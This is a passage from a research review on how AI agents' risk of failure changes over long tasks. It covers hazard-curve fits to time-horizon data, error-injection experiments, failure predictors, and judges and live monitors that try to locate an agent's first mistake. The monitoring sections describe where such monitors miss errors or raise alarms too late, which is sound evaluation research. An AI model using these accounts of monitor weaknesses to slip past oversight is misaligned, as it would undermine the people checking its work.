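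People's results didn't fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the real gap is larger than he says. He suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the figures might only reflect a mix of people of different ability.

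### Curves with a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the hazard, (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1), changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, it drops by 24% every time t doubles.

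Every agent's k was below 1, which means its hazard, or risk of failure at each point, fell as the task went on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote in February that this had convinced him his assumption of a constant hazard was probably wrong. The agents' values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people, and changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point, but it fell over time in much the same way as for older models.

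The value of k matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal away from it. For a worker with a 50% horizon of one hour, the Weibull formula gives:

| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.4 hours | 26 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

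A lower k therefore raises the success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. It also makes high reliability much harder to reach. An agent with a 17-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 15 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about 53 seconds if k were 0.6. No task takes a person 0.04 seconds, so the bottom row is an extrapolation.

METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but according to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull fit. The difference in shape can't explain all of that gap. If a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a curve of METR's type agree at both 50% and 80%, their 99% horizons differ only about twofold, so the fitted curves must already disagree at lower success rates. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows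 the 99% horizons. That seems right, and it is a problem because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Zhao objects that a falling hazard across a set of tasks doesn't show that the risk falls during any one task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half have a constant rate of 10%. The success rates on a task of t minutes are then e^(−0.01t) and e^(−0.10t):

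| Task length | Success on the easier half | Success on the harder half | Average success | Hazard of the average curve, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 3.6% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 5% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 1.0% |

The last column is the average failure rate among the runs still going. At 30 minutes it is (0.01 × 0.741 + 0.10 × 0.050) / (0.741 + 0.050), or 1.6%. It has dropped by more than two thirds because nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier tasks. A Weibull curve through the average success rates at 10 and 60 minutes would have a k of 0.58, almost exactly the value that looked typical of agents.

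Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He was persuaded in 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every model. But the models all worked on the same tasks, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have lowered every estimate.

Zhao proves that tasks with constant hazards could have produced METR's curve if β is 1 or less. If tasks differ only by a multiplier on their hazard, the k within each task can be β or any higher value. A curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from hazards that fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise steadily (k = 2). All three give exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

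Human minutes are also a problematic measure of how much work an agent has done without failing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, the hazard of the pooled curve is close to zero there and rises again afterwards. No Weibull curve can reproduce this, because a Weibull hazard cannot fall and then rise.

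### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent solves half of all 30-minute tasks. Two runs on the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, but 50% of the time if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the others. In METR's data, the tasks differ a lot. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

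Zhao uses this agreement to estimate k. For a task of length t with a constant hazard λ, two runs both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs on a 30-minute task both succeed in (0.741² + 0.050²) / 2, or 28%, of cases, which is the success rate of single runs on 60-minute tasks.

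In general, two runs on a task of length t both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant (k = 1), about 3.2 if k is 0.6, and about 1.4 if k is 2. The horizontal distance between the curves for pairs and single runs therefore gives k, whatever the mixture of tasks.

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, looking separately at the leading agents, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For GPT-5 in the newer release, k came out at about 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.8. That would mean a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits seemed to show. The table gives the number of leading agents whose whole interval lay above 1:

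| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Runs that start together may share a technical fault, which would make them agree more often and raise k. The second row therefore uses pairs from separate batches, which avoid most of this problem. The newer release has enough of these pairs for only five leading agents.

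The last row shows a more serious weakness. Restricting the newer release to tasks that people had been timed on removed the evidence for a rising hazard. Some loss was likely because fewer tasks give wider intervals. But the median estimate of k across all the agents in that release also moved closer to 1, from about 1.5 to 1.3. The newer release is also not an independent test of the older one, because they share 155 tasks.

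No agent's interval lay entirely below 1 in any of these analyses. Zhao calls this a failure to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard doesn't fall.

### The prefix assumption

Repeated runs account for differences between tasks of the same length, but the method still compares short tasks with long ones. Reading the result as a change in risk during a task requires assuming that the first 30 minutes of a two-hour task are as hard as a 30-minute task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

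The assumption that a long task begins like a short one could easily be false. A longer task may have more files, longer instructions and more requirements from the start. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure at every step of a 24-step task and a 2% risk at every step of a 48-step task. It completes 79% of the short tasks and 38% of the long ones. Someone who knew only these completion rates and assumed that the long task began like the short one would calculate a risk of 1% per step in the first half of the long task and 3% in the second. The risk would seem to triple halfway through, although it is constant within each task.

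Final results can seldom show that the early risk of failure differs between short and long tasks. Zhao proves that if an agent's success on each task falls as the task gets longer, there is always a model with the same early risk for both that fits the final results exactly. No statistical method can then use those results to distinguish that model from one in which the early risk differs. Testing whether the risk is the same requires recording whether runs are still correct at a fixed point, on short and long tasks that begin in the same way.

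### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao built such tasks from simple arithmetic. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. If it starts at 2 and the first entries are 3 and 1, the first result is 7. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on steps 1 to 24 must come from the rest of the task.

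There were four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao fixed the main analyses in writing before seeing the results, but did not lodge the plans with an outside registry. The table shows how many percentage points fewer runs got all the shared steps right in the longer version:

| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Fall in accuracy (95% interval) |
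|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | First 24 of 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48 of 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The two middle rows with "replication" in their names belong to one experiment. The prefix assumption failed every time it was tested. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended at step 24, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

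Under Qwen3-8B's recommended settings, the longer version of the task reduced accuracy late in the steps that both versions shared. The first six steps were equally accurate in both. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs with no earlier error was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

Asking for more steps caused only part of the drop in accuracy, because longer tasks also had longer lists. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave models the full-length lists but asked for only the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more results lowered it by 1.3 points, which could be chance. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and asking for more results lowered it by 11.4.

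Some of the effect in gpt-oss-20b came from runs that gave no readable answer, which counted as failures. These made up 69 of the 800 runs on the longest tasks. Even if all 69 had been right on the shared steps, accuracy would still have fallen by at least 22.8 points.

The experiments also show directly that risk rose during the task for at least some of the problems, without assuming that short and long tasks are alike. If the average hazard hadn't risen, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting 24 right, since the second half would be no riskier than the first. In the pilot, the share of runs that were right through step 48 was 49.5 points below this minimum. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, it was 13.2 points below.

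The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, with the correct starting number, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. Models in the running-sum experiment of Sinha and colleagues also did better with less history in view. Zhao's test doesn't separate the effect of the shorter lists from that of removing the model's own earlier reasoning.

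These results weaken the case for a rising hazard in METR's data, even though the hazard rose in the experiments. If longer tasks are harder from the start, Zhao's method will give a higher k than the k that applies within a task. In all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B, estimates from final results were higher than estimates that followed the runs step by step. Nobody has yet tested whether METR's longer tasks are harder from the start. Arithmetic on lists also differs greatly from an agent's work, where a bug fix that takes a person eight hours has no natural one-hour version to compare it with.

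### Following the risk step by step

A study avoids the prefix assumption if every run has the same maximum length and the researchers record the step at which each one fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* did this with an adaptation of the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delayed rewards. An agent can take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps, which ends the run, or wait until the end and receive two. Taking one early counts as failure. The researchers ran eight models 84,540 times in all, and modelled the hazard h(t) as

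log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + effects of the model and the conditions.

Each step has its own αₜ, so the risk can rise or fall in any pattern over time. The conditions included the character the agent had to play and whether it could see other agents' choices.

Over all runs, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step, and the risk at later steps averaged less than 1%. Differences between runs could explain much of this drop. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of taking it at any step by 8.65, so the agents most likely to fail tended to do so early and were no longer counted in the later steps.

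The pattern also varied by model: the risk stayed almost flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had most of its risk at the start. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. A mixture of constant hazards can only produce a falling curve, so the late peak suggests that the risk rose during some of those runs.

This doesn't mean that these models would make more errors late in a piece of work. Giving in is a choice rather than a mistake in a calculation, and the prompt told the agents how long they had waited. Of the agents that gave in during the last six steps, 19.7% cited tiredness, boredom or effort, compared with 10.6% of all agents that gave in. The researchers think the models were probably reproducing the way people talk about waiting, or responding to the task's cues about time.

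## Does the timing of the first error predict failure?

In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, the risk of a first error rose as a task went on. This result doesn't show whether an error at step 30 does as much damage as one at step 3. Even if early errors are correlated with failure, the difficulty of the task might be a better predictor, or it might be impossible to locate the first error until the run is over.

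Runs with an early first error would fail more often even if early errors were no worse than late ones. Suppose each step of a 50-step run has a 5% chance of an error, and every error has a 20% chance of ruining the run, wherever it occurs. A run whose first error comes at step 5 then has a 49% chance of failing, compared with 24% for a run whose first error comes at step 45, because further errors can occur in the remaining 45 steps rather than in only 5.

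Agents tend to make their first error sooner on hard tasks and are also more likely to fail them, which strengthens the link between early errors and failure. To measure how much harm an error's position causes by itself, researchers therefore need an experiment in which they choose where the error goes.

### Errors planted early, midway and late

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports such an experiment on short chains of reasoning. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model, first answered questions from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BBH (harder reasoning puzzles). The researchers kept 7,691 correct answers with at least three steps. They altered one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number, while others asserted that a wrong option was right or ruled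 out the correct one. Over about 21,000 continuations, the model responded as follows:

| Position of the altered step | Ignored the error and answered correctly | Corrected the error | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| 50% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

Early errors led to more wrong answers, even though the model seems to have corrected more of them. The last column is the most reliable, because human annotators thought the model had ignored the error in many of the apparent corrections.

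An early error also leaves the model more steps to write. The model answered wrongly 19.7% of the time when one or two steps remained after the error, and 41.0% of the time when nine or more did. To test position separately, the study compared only errors with three or four steps remaining. The model answered wrongly after 29.4% of these errors when they came early, 23.1% when they came in the middle and 30.6% when they came late, so the failure rate no longer fell steadily as errors came later.

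The mix of tasks probably explains much of this. In the late group, errors led to wrong answers in 38.1% of BBH chains but only 4.8% of GSM8K chains. The study describes the late group as short chains from hard tasks, but a chain with three or four steps left at its 75% mark must have roughly 12 to 16 steps, while one with three or four left at its 25% mark has only about four or five. Comparing early and late errors with the same number of steps remaining therefore means comparing short chains with long ones, which can come from different kinds of question.

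The study ranks difficulty above position because failure rates differ more between tasks than between early and late errors. Across all positions, errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. That is a range of 37 points, compared with 11 points between early and late errors. Human checks suggest that the BBH figure is too high, but the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

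This ranking seems reasonable, but the study had too little data to separate the effects of position, remaining steps and difficulty in one analysis. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the study's statistical model explained, but that figure comes from comparing difficulty with the type of alteration and doesn't take position into account.

The planted errors also differ from natural ones because the model did not make them itself. Every chain had led to a right answer before it was altered, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions the model usually gets wrong. Some early alterations may have caused wrong answers simply by making the model write most of the solution again. Rewording a step at each position without changing its meaning would show how often that happens.

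In another injection experiment, *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) found instead that errors near the end of a chain of clinical reasoning did more harm than errors near the start. But the experiment measured harm by how evaluators rated the reasoning, and they may give more weight to what they read last.

### Wrong first steps

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* argues that the first step affects the final answer most. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems, and the paper treated the first step as ending where the model wrote "Alternatively". On the 38 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower after a wrong first step.

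The gap was 43 points for problems in the hardest third of the difficulty range and 33 points for those in the easiest third. Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole gap, although it still varied within each group.

The study judged each first step by the answer the model gave from it, so the gap may mainly reflect the model's tendency to keep an answer it has reached.

The study also altered first steps directly. It took the closing explanation from a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then received this text as its own first step and continued:

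| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

A wrong first step can therefore cause failure. The experiment doesn't show that a wrong first step is worse than a wrong later one, because it didn't test the same text at a later position. The altered step was also close to a complete solution, much like the wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues gave to reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a small slip in the opening lines.

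The losses were much smaller on LaBoR, a benchmark of 53 competition problems from the same study. Each problem comes with a wrong first step written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter version recovered from these steps. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the wrong step than with the problem alone, a difference of about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% either way.

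LaBoR tests models on the same problems with and without the wrong step, so differences in difficulty don't affect the result. But the problems are hard enough that models often fail even without the wrong step, which limits how far their accuracy can drop.

### Time to spread and time to repair

In the pen problem, the wrong product at step 2 affects every later calculation, while a mistake in subtracting the rent at step 5 affects only the final answer. But the model has four steps left to detect the first mistake and only one to detect the second.

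The three-state model of Wang and colleagues shows how much the extra time could be worth. If an error has a chance r of repair and a chance b of becoming permanent at each step, the chance of repair within the next m steps is

r / (r + b) × (1 − (1 − r − b)ᵐ).

With r = 0.10 and b = 0.05, an error has a 37% chance of repair when 5 steps remain and a 64% chance when 20 remain. Under these assumptions, extra steps can only raise the chance of repair. Early errors will do more harm than late ones only if something outweighs this advantage, for example if more of them affect the answer or if they become much harder to undo as other work builds on them.

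The planted errors in Gemma's chains may show the first effect. By the 75% mark, most of the correct working is already in the text, and the model can often finish from it without using the altered step. When the error is planted early, the model has less correct working to use.

Agents can also make late mistakes that more time wouldn't fix. An agent that emails the wrong person can't recall the message, and one that submits the wrong file may not get another turn to correct it. The harm depends on whether the agent can reverse the action, but final submissions come at the end. Late errors could therefore be worse in agent runs even if early errors are worse in written reasoning.

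### Difficulty hidden in the predictions

Researchers usually evaluate failure predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well without using any information from the run. In its example, an agent attempts two bug fixes ten times each and succeeds nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is only 0.5, because all attempts at the same task get the same score.

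In large collections, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind an AUROC are between different tasks or different models. The table shows what remained when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs by the same model on the same task. The data are 80,036 software runs by three Llama-3 models:

| What the predictor knows | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
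| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Predictions within a task improved as the run went on. The score rose from 0.51 at turn 1 to 0.60 at turn 10 even among runs that lasted at least ten turns, so short runs dropping out of the later rows doesn't explain the improvement.

For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the predictor's score within a task stayed at about 0.50 through turn 20, over 67,074 runs. In a third collection, covering 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, stopping some of them at turn five helped only if the predictor scored at least 0.84 within a task.

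In the third collection, task difficulty predicted failure better than the events of the run did. Difficulty, measured by how often the model failed the same task in its other runs, gave an AUROC of 0.894 over all runs. A predictor that used the complete record of the current run, but not the model's past results on the task, reached 0.726. Combining the two gave 0.923, only 0.029 more than difficulty alone.

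Studies of written reasoning have the same issue. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a published method that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from its internal state after only four tokens. The method's AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, about chance, among answers to the same problem.

In a separate test on two small models, adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a measure of difficulty raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for that change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

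These predictors had no information about where the first error was. Those for agents used features such as message length, repetition and words that indicate errors. The results therefore show that such features are of little help in predicting failure early in a run, and a predictor that could recognise the first error might do better. The results don't directly test whether the position of that error predicts failure better than difficulty does.

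Dixit and colleagues measure the position of the first error as a fraction of the run's total length, and treat a later first error as better. This measure can describe finished runs, but it can't forecast failure during a run, because the final length isn't known yet.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much such fractions can reveal about the outcome. One predictor scored 0.63 when given the first 25% of each run, but 0.57 when given a similar amount by taking the same number of turns from every run. The final length alone scored 0.61.

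### Successful and failed runs of the same task

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) tested whether failed attempts leave the usual path early. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 cases, the same model succeeded at a task in some attempts and failed in others. Comparing those attempts controls for task difficulty and model ability.

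For each task, Lee identified a usual set of tools, those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it used from the usual set, divided by the number of different tools in the usual set and the run combined. If the usual set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, its adherence is 3/5, or 0.6. Adherence was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task.

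The difference emerged mostly in the last quarter of the run. It was close to zero a tenth of the way through, 0.011 at a quarter, 0.012 at half, 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. The step at which a run first used an unusual tool had almost no correlation with success (−0.02). Lee concludes that failure comes from gradual drift rather than one wrong turn near the start.

The correlation comes closest to testing timing directly, and it suggests that an early departure from the usual tools is a poor warning sign. The evidence for gradual drift is weaker. Only the last two differences were statistically significant, but the difference at three quarters was barely larger than at one quarter, so the figures don't show a steady build-up. Most of the increase came in the last quarter, when a successful run saves or submits its result and a failed run may not.

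The measure would also miss many early errors because it records only which tools an agent used. Searching for the wrong customer uses the same tool as searching for the right one. An agent that makes this mistake may not need an unusual tool until much later, when the search has produced nothing useful. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that faults tend to occur early but become visible later. The timing analysis also left out runs with fewer than four tool calls, some of which may have failed almost at once.

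Lee's own example looks more like a wrong turn than gradual drift. The task was to create a milestone, a marker for a project goal, on the software site GitHub. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same first five choices, used an unusual tool at step 6 and then made 32 more unusual tool calls without writing the required file. The runs therefore separated at the last step of the successful run, but only about 16% of the way through the failed one.

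Lee also found that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual, after allowing for each run's general tendency to use such tools. This could mean that one unusual call leads to another, or that agents use the same tool several times in a row. Lee reports that agents retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

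### A study that could settle the question

Lee proposes splitting each run into two copies three quarters of the way through. One copy would continue unchanged, while the other would receive a hint or a corrected sequence of tool calls. This would test whether correcting late drift helps, but comparing early errors with late ones would require splits at several points.

A fuller study could use tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, in an environment that researchers can restore to any earlier state. They would take runs with no error up to step 5 and step 25, for example, and sample the agent's next step many times. From each point, they would continue some copies after a correct step and others after one of the agent's own wrong steps. The harm at step t would be

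H(t) = P(success | correct step at t) − P(success | wrong step at t),

with everything before step t the same in both cases. Unlike the definitions of a decisive error in Who&When and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), this one lets the agent continue with its usual mistakes and repairs.

The study would also have to separate the age of an error from the time left to fix it. Bulut found a similar difficulty with apparent breakthroughs, the moments when a model's partial reasoning suddenly seems to make a problem solvable. Most only marked the point where the remaining work began to fit within the token limit. Similarly, a late error could look irreparable because the run is about to reach its limit. Each comparison would therefore need one version with a fixed total number of steps and another with the same number of steps after the error.

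Such a study would be large but feasible. If success rates are near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between H(5) and H(25) requires about 800 independent continuations in each of the four conditions, or 3,200 in total. The real number would be higher because continuations of the same task tend to resemble one another, and the sample would need to cover many tasks.

Testing whether the timing of the first error predicts failure would require a separate set of ordinary runs. Annotators would mark the first error while seeing only the steps up to a fixed point, so that the outcome couldn't influence them. One predictor would use only the agent's success rate on the task in other runs, and a second would also use whether an error had occurred and at which step. The position of the error would be useful only if the second predictor better separated successful from failed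 runs of the same task.

If late errors did more harm when the total number of steps was fixed, but not when agents had the same number of steps left after the error, reserving steps for repairs might help. If late errors did more harm in both cases, the likely causes would be actions the agent can't undo or mistakes it can't recognise, and extra steps would do little about either.

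## Can a monitor catch an error as it happens?

A monitor that watches a run in progress can use only the steps so far, while a judge that reads the finished run can also use what followed a mistake, including the error messages it caused. The monitor's alarm helps only if it comes while the agent can still recover. In the command-line study, the median first symptom came after the median lock-in. A monitor that needs a symptom to detect a mistake will often be too late, though a judge can still trace the symptom back to the mistake for debugging.

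### Judging finished runs

Rahman and colleagues gave six models the complete runs in TRAVERSE and asked each model for the step of the first mistake, if there was one. The last two columns cover software engineering only, and the final one follows from the precision and recall that the researchers report:

| Judge | Exact step found, software | Exact step found, terminal | Runs with a mistake flagged | Clean runs flagged |
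|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

Each judge found the exact step of the mistake in less than a third of software runs and of terminal runs. Many misses were close, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half the runs of each kind. In bioinformatics it found the exact step 63% of the time, but those runs are much shorter, so there are fewer steps to choose from.

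Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. They measure detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the judge flags). The best F1 scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal tasks. A judge that flagged every run would score almost as well, at 67.5% and 85.7%, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs contain a mistake.

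On software runs, the judges also erred in different directions. GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the clean runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the runs with a mistake. On terminal tasks, both raised many false alarms, with Claude flagging about half of the clean runs and GPT-5.5 about 80%. The bias therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, so a correction developed for one kind of task may not work for another.

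According to Wang, Feng and colleagues, asking a model to find the errors in a research agent's run is unreliable because the model may mistake harmless exploration for an error, concentrate on the final answer, or miss an early claim that the agent never checked. A successful outcome doesn't show that a run was free of errors either, since 36.9% of the successful runs they annotated contained some. Their alternative, DRIFT, lists each claim the agent makes and where the agent reuses it, checks the claim against the evidence in the run, and traces which unsupported claims affected the answer. DRIFT improved accuracy in finding the first error by up to 30 percentage points. It relies on later steps, because a name that an agent tries in a search does no harm until the agent treats it as the answer.

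*Error Trace Regression* also works from complete runs. It compares each step with a reference set of healthy runs. It found the step where the failure began 81% of the time, while a method based on the probabilities the model gave its own words found it 47% of the time. Neither figure accounts for false alarms.

### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, to test whether a small model could learn to locate mistakes. Their annotated runs showed which steps were wrong but not why, so they gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels and had it write analyses explaining them. They kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses on software and terminal runs. It then wrote four analyses for each run, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones that agreed best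 with the labels.

The reward for agreement needed some care. About 91% of the steps in the training data were correct, so a verifier can match most labels by calling everything correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts and R_i the share of wrong steps that it flags. For a failed run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, the two recalls combine as follows:

| Verifier's verdicts | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
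|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags two wrong steps and three correct ones | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

An average would give half marks to a verifier that found no errors, whereas the product gives it zero. Rewarding only a perfect set of labels would also give that verifier zero, but a single mistake in a long run would then forfeit the whole reward, so the model would rarely get any signal to learn from.

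The product has a similar weakness at the start of training, because it stays at zero until Scout catches at least one real mistake. If all four analyses of a run miss everything, they score the same, and comparing them provides no training signal. The full reward for a failed run is therefore 0.7 × R_c × R_i, plus 0.3 if Scout correctly classifies the run as containing a mistake. For a clean run, Scout earns the 0.7 only by accepting every step.

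Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges on 258 runs kept out of training, and in bioinformatics, which its training didn't include. The text gives no accuracy figure for Scout, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Scout learned from labels made under the same rules as the test labels, while the other judges had only a written definition, so part of its advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits. The researchers use Scout to choose among an agent's finished attempts, and suggest that a verifier like it could one day stop an agent mid-run. But Scout was trained and tested on complete runs, so the results don't show whether it would detect a mistake early enough to do that.

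### Where an error shows and where it was made

The usual way to check reasoning step by step is to ask whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, from September 2026, points out that the first step to fail this check may not be the one that introduced the error. A wrong step can look plausible when it appears, and only a later step that depends on it looks wrong. The GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong folder is an extreme case.

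The paper's method, PRO, adds a second check, for whether a step gives a valid basis for the next one. The paper proves that two solutions can get identical results on the first check at every step and still differ in which step is the first to fail either check, so no rule that uses only the first check can always find that step. This result follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't show how often the problem arises. It also doesn't rule out live monitoring, since the second check needs only one more step and a monitor could run one step behind the agent.

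The rest of PRO needs the finished text. It breaks doubtful passages into smaller pieces, picks up to five suspected errors from the whole solution, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. On grade-school problems from *ProcessBench*, it located between 0 and 6 percentage points more errors than a method that only checks forwards, depending on the model. On medical reasoning with planted errors, it located 8 to 15 points more, but it also rejected 2 to 11 points more of the correct solutions, so part of the gain came from flagging errors more readily.

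The clearest support comes from sums over triangles of numbers, where the researchers could vary the depth of the reasoning. With Llama 3.3 70B, PRO scored one point lower than the forward-only method on the smallest triangles but ten points higher on the largest (56.5% against 46.6%). This would be expected if deeper problems put more steps between an error and its first symptom. PRO's own score still fell from 98.4% to 56.5% as the triangles grew, so looking at later steps only partly offset the difficulty of deeper problems.

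### Watching a run in progress

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested a monitor that was shown only the steps so far. They took 600 command-line runs, half of them failures, and cut them off at various points to make 2,659 prefixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each prefix without knowing the outcome and judged whether the run had already passed its lock-in point.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when it knew just the name of the task, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. How much the requirements helped depended on what had caused the failure:

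| Cause of the failure | Caught with the task name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
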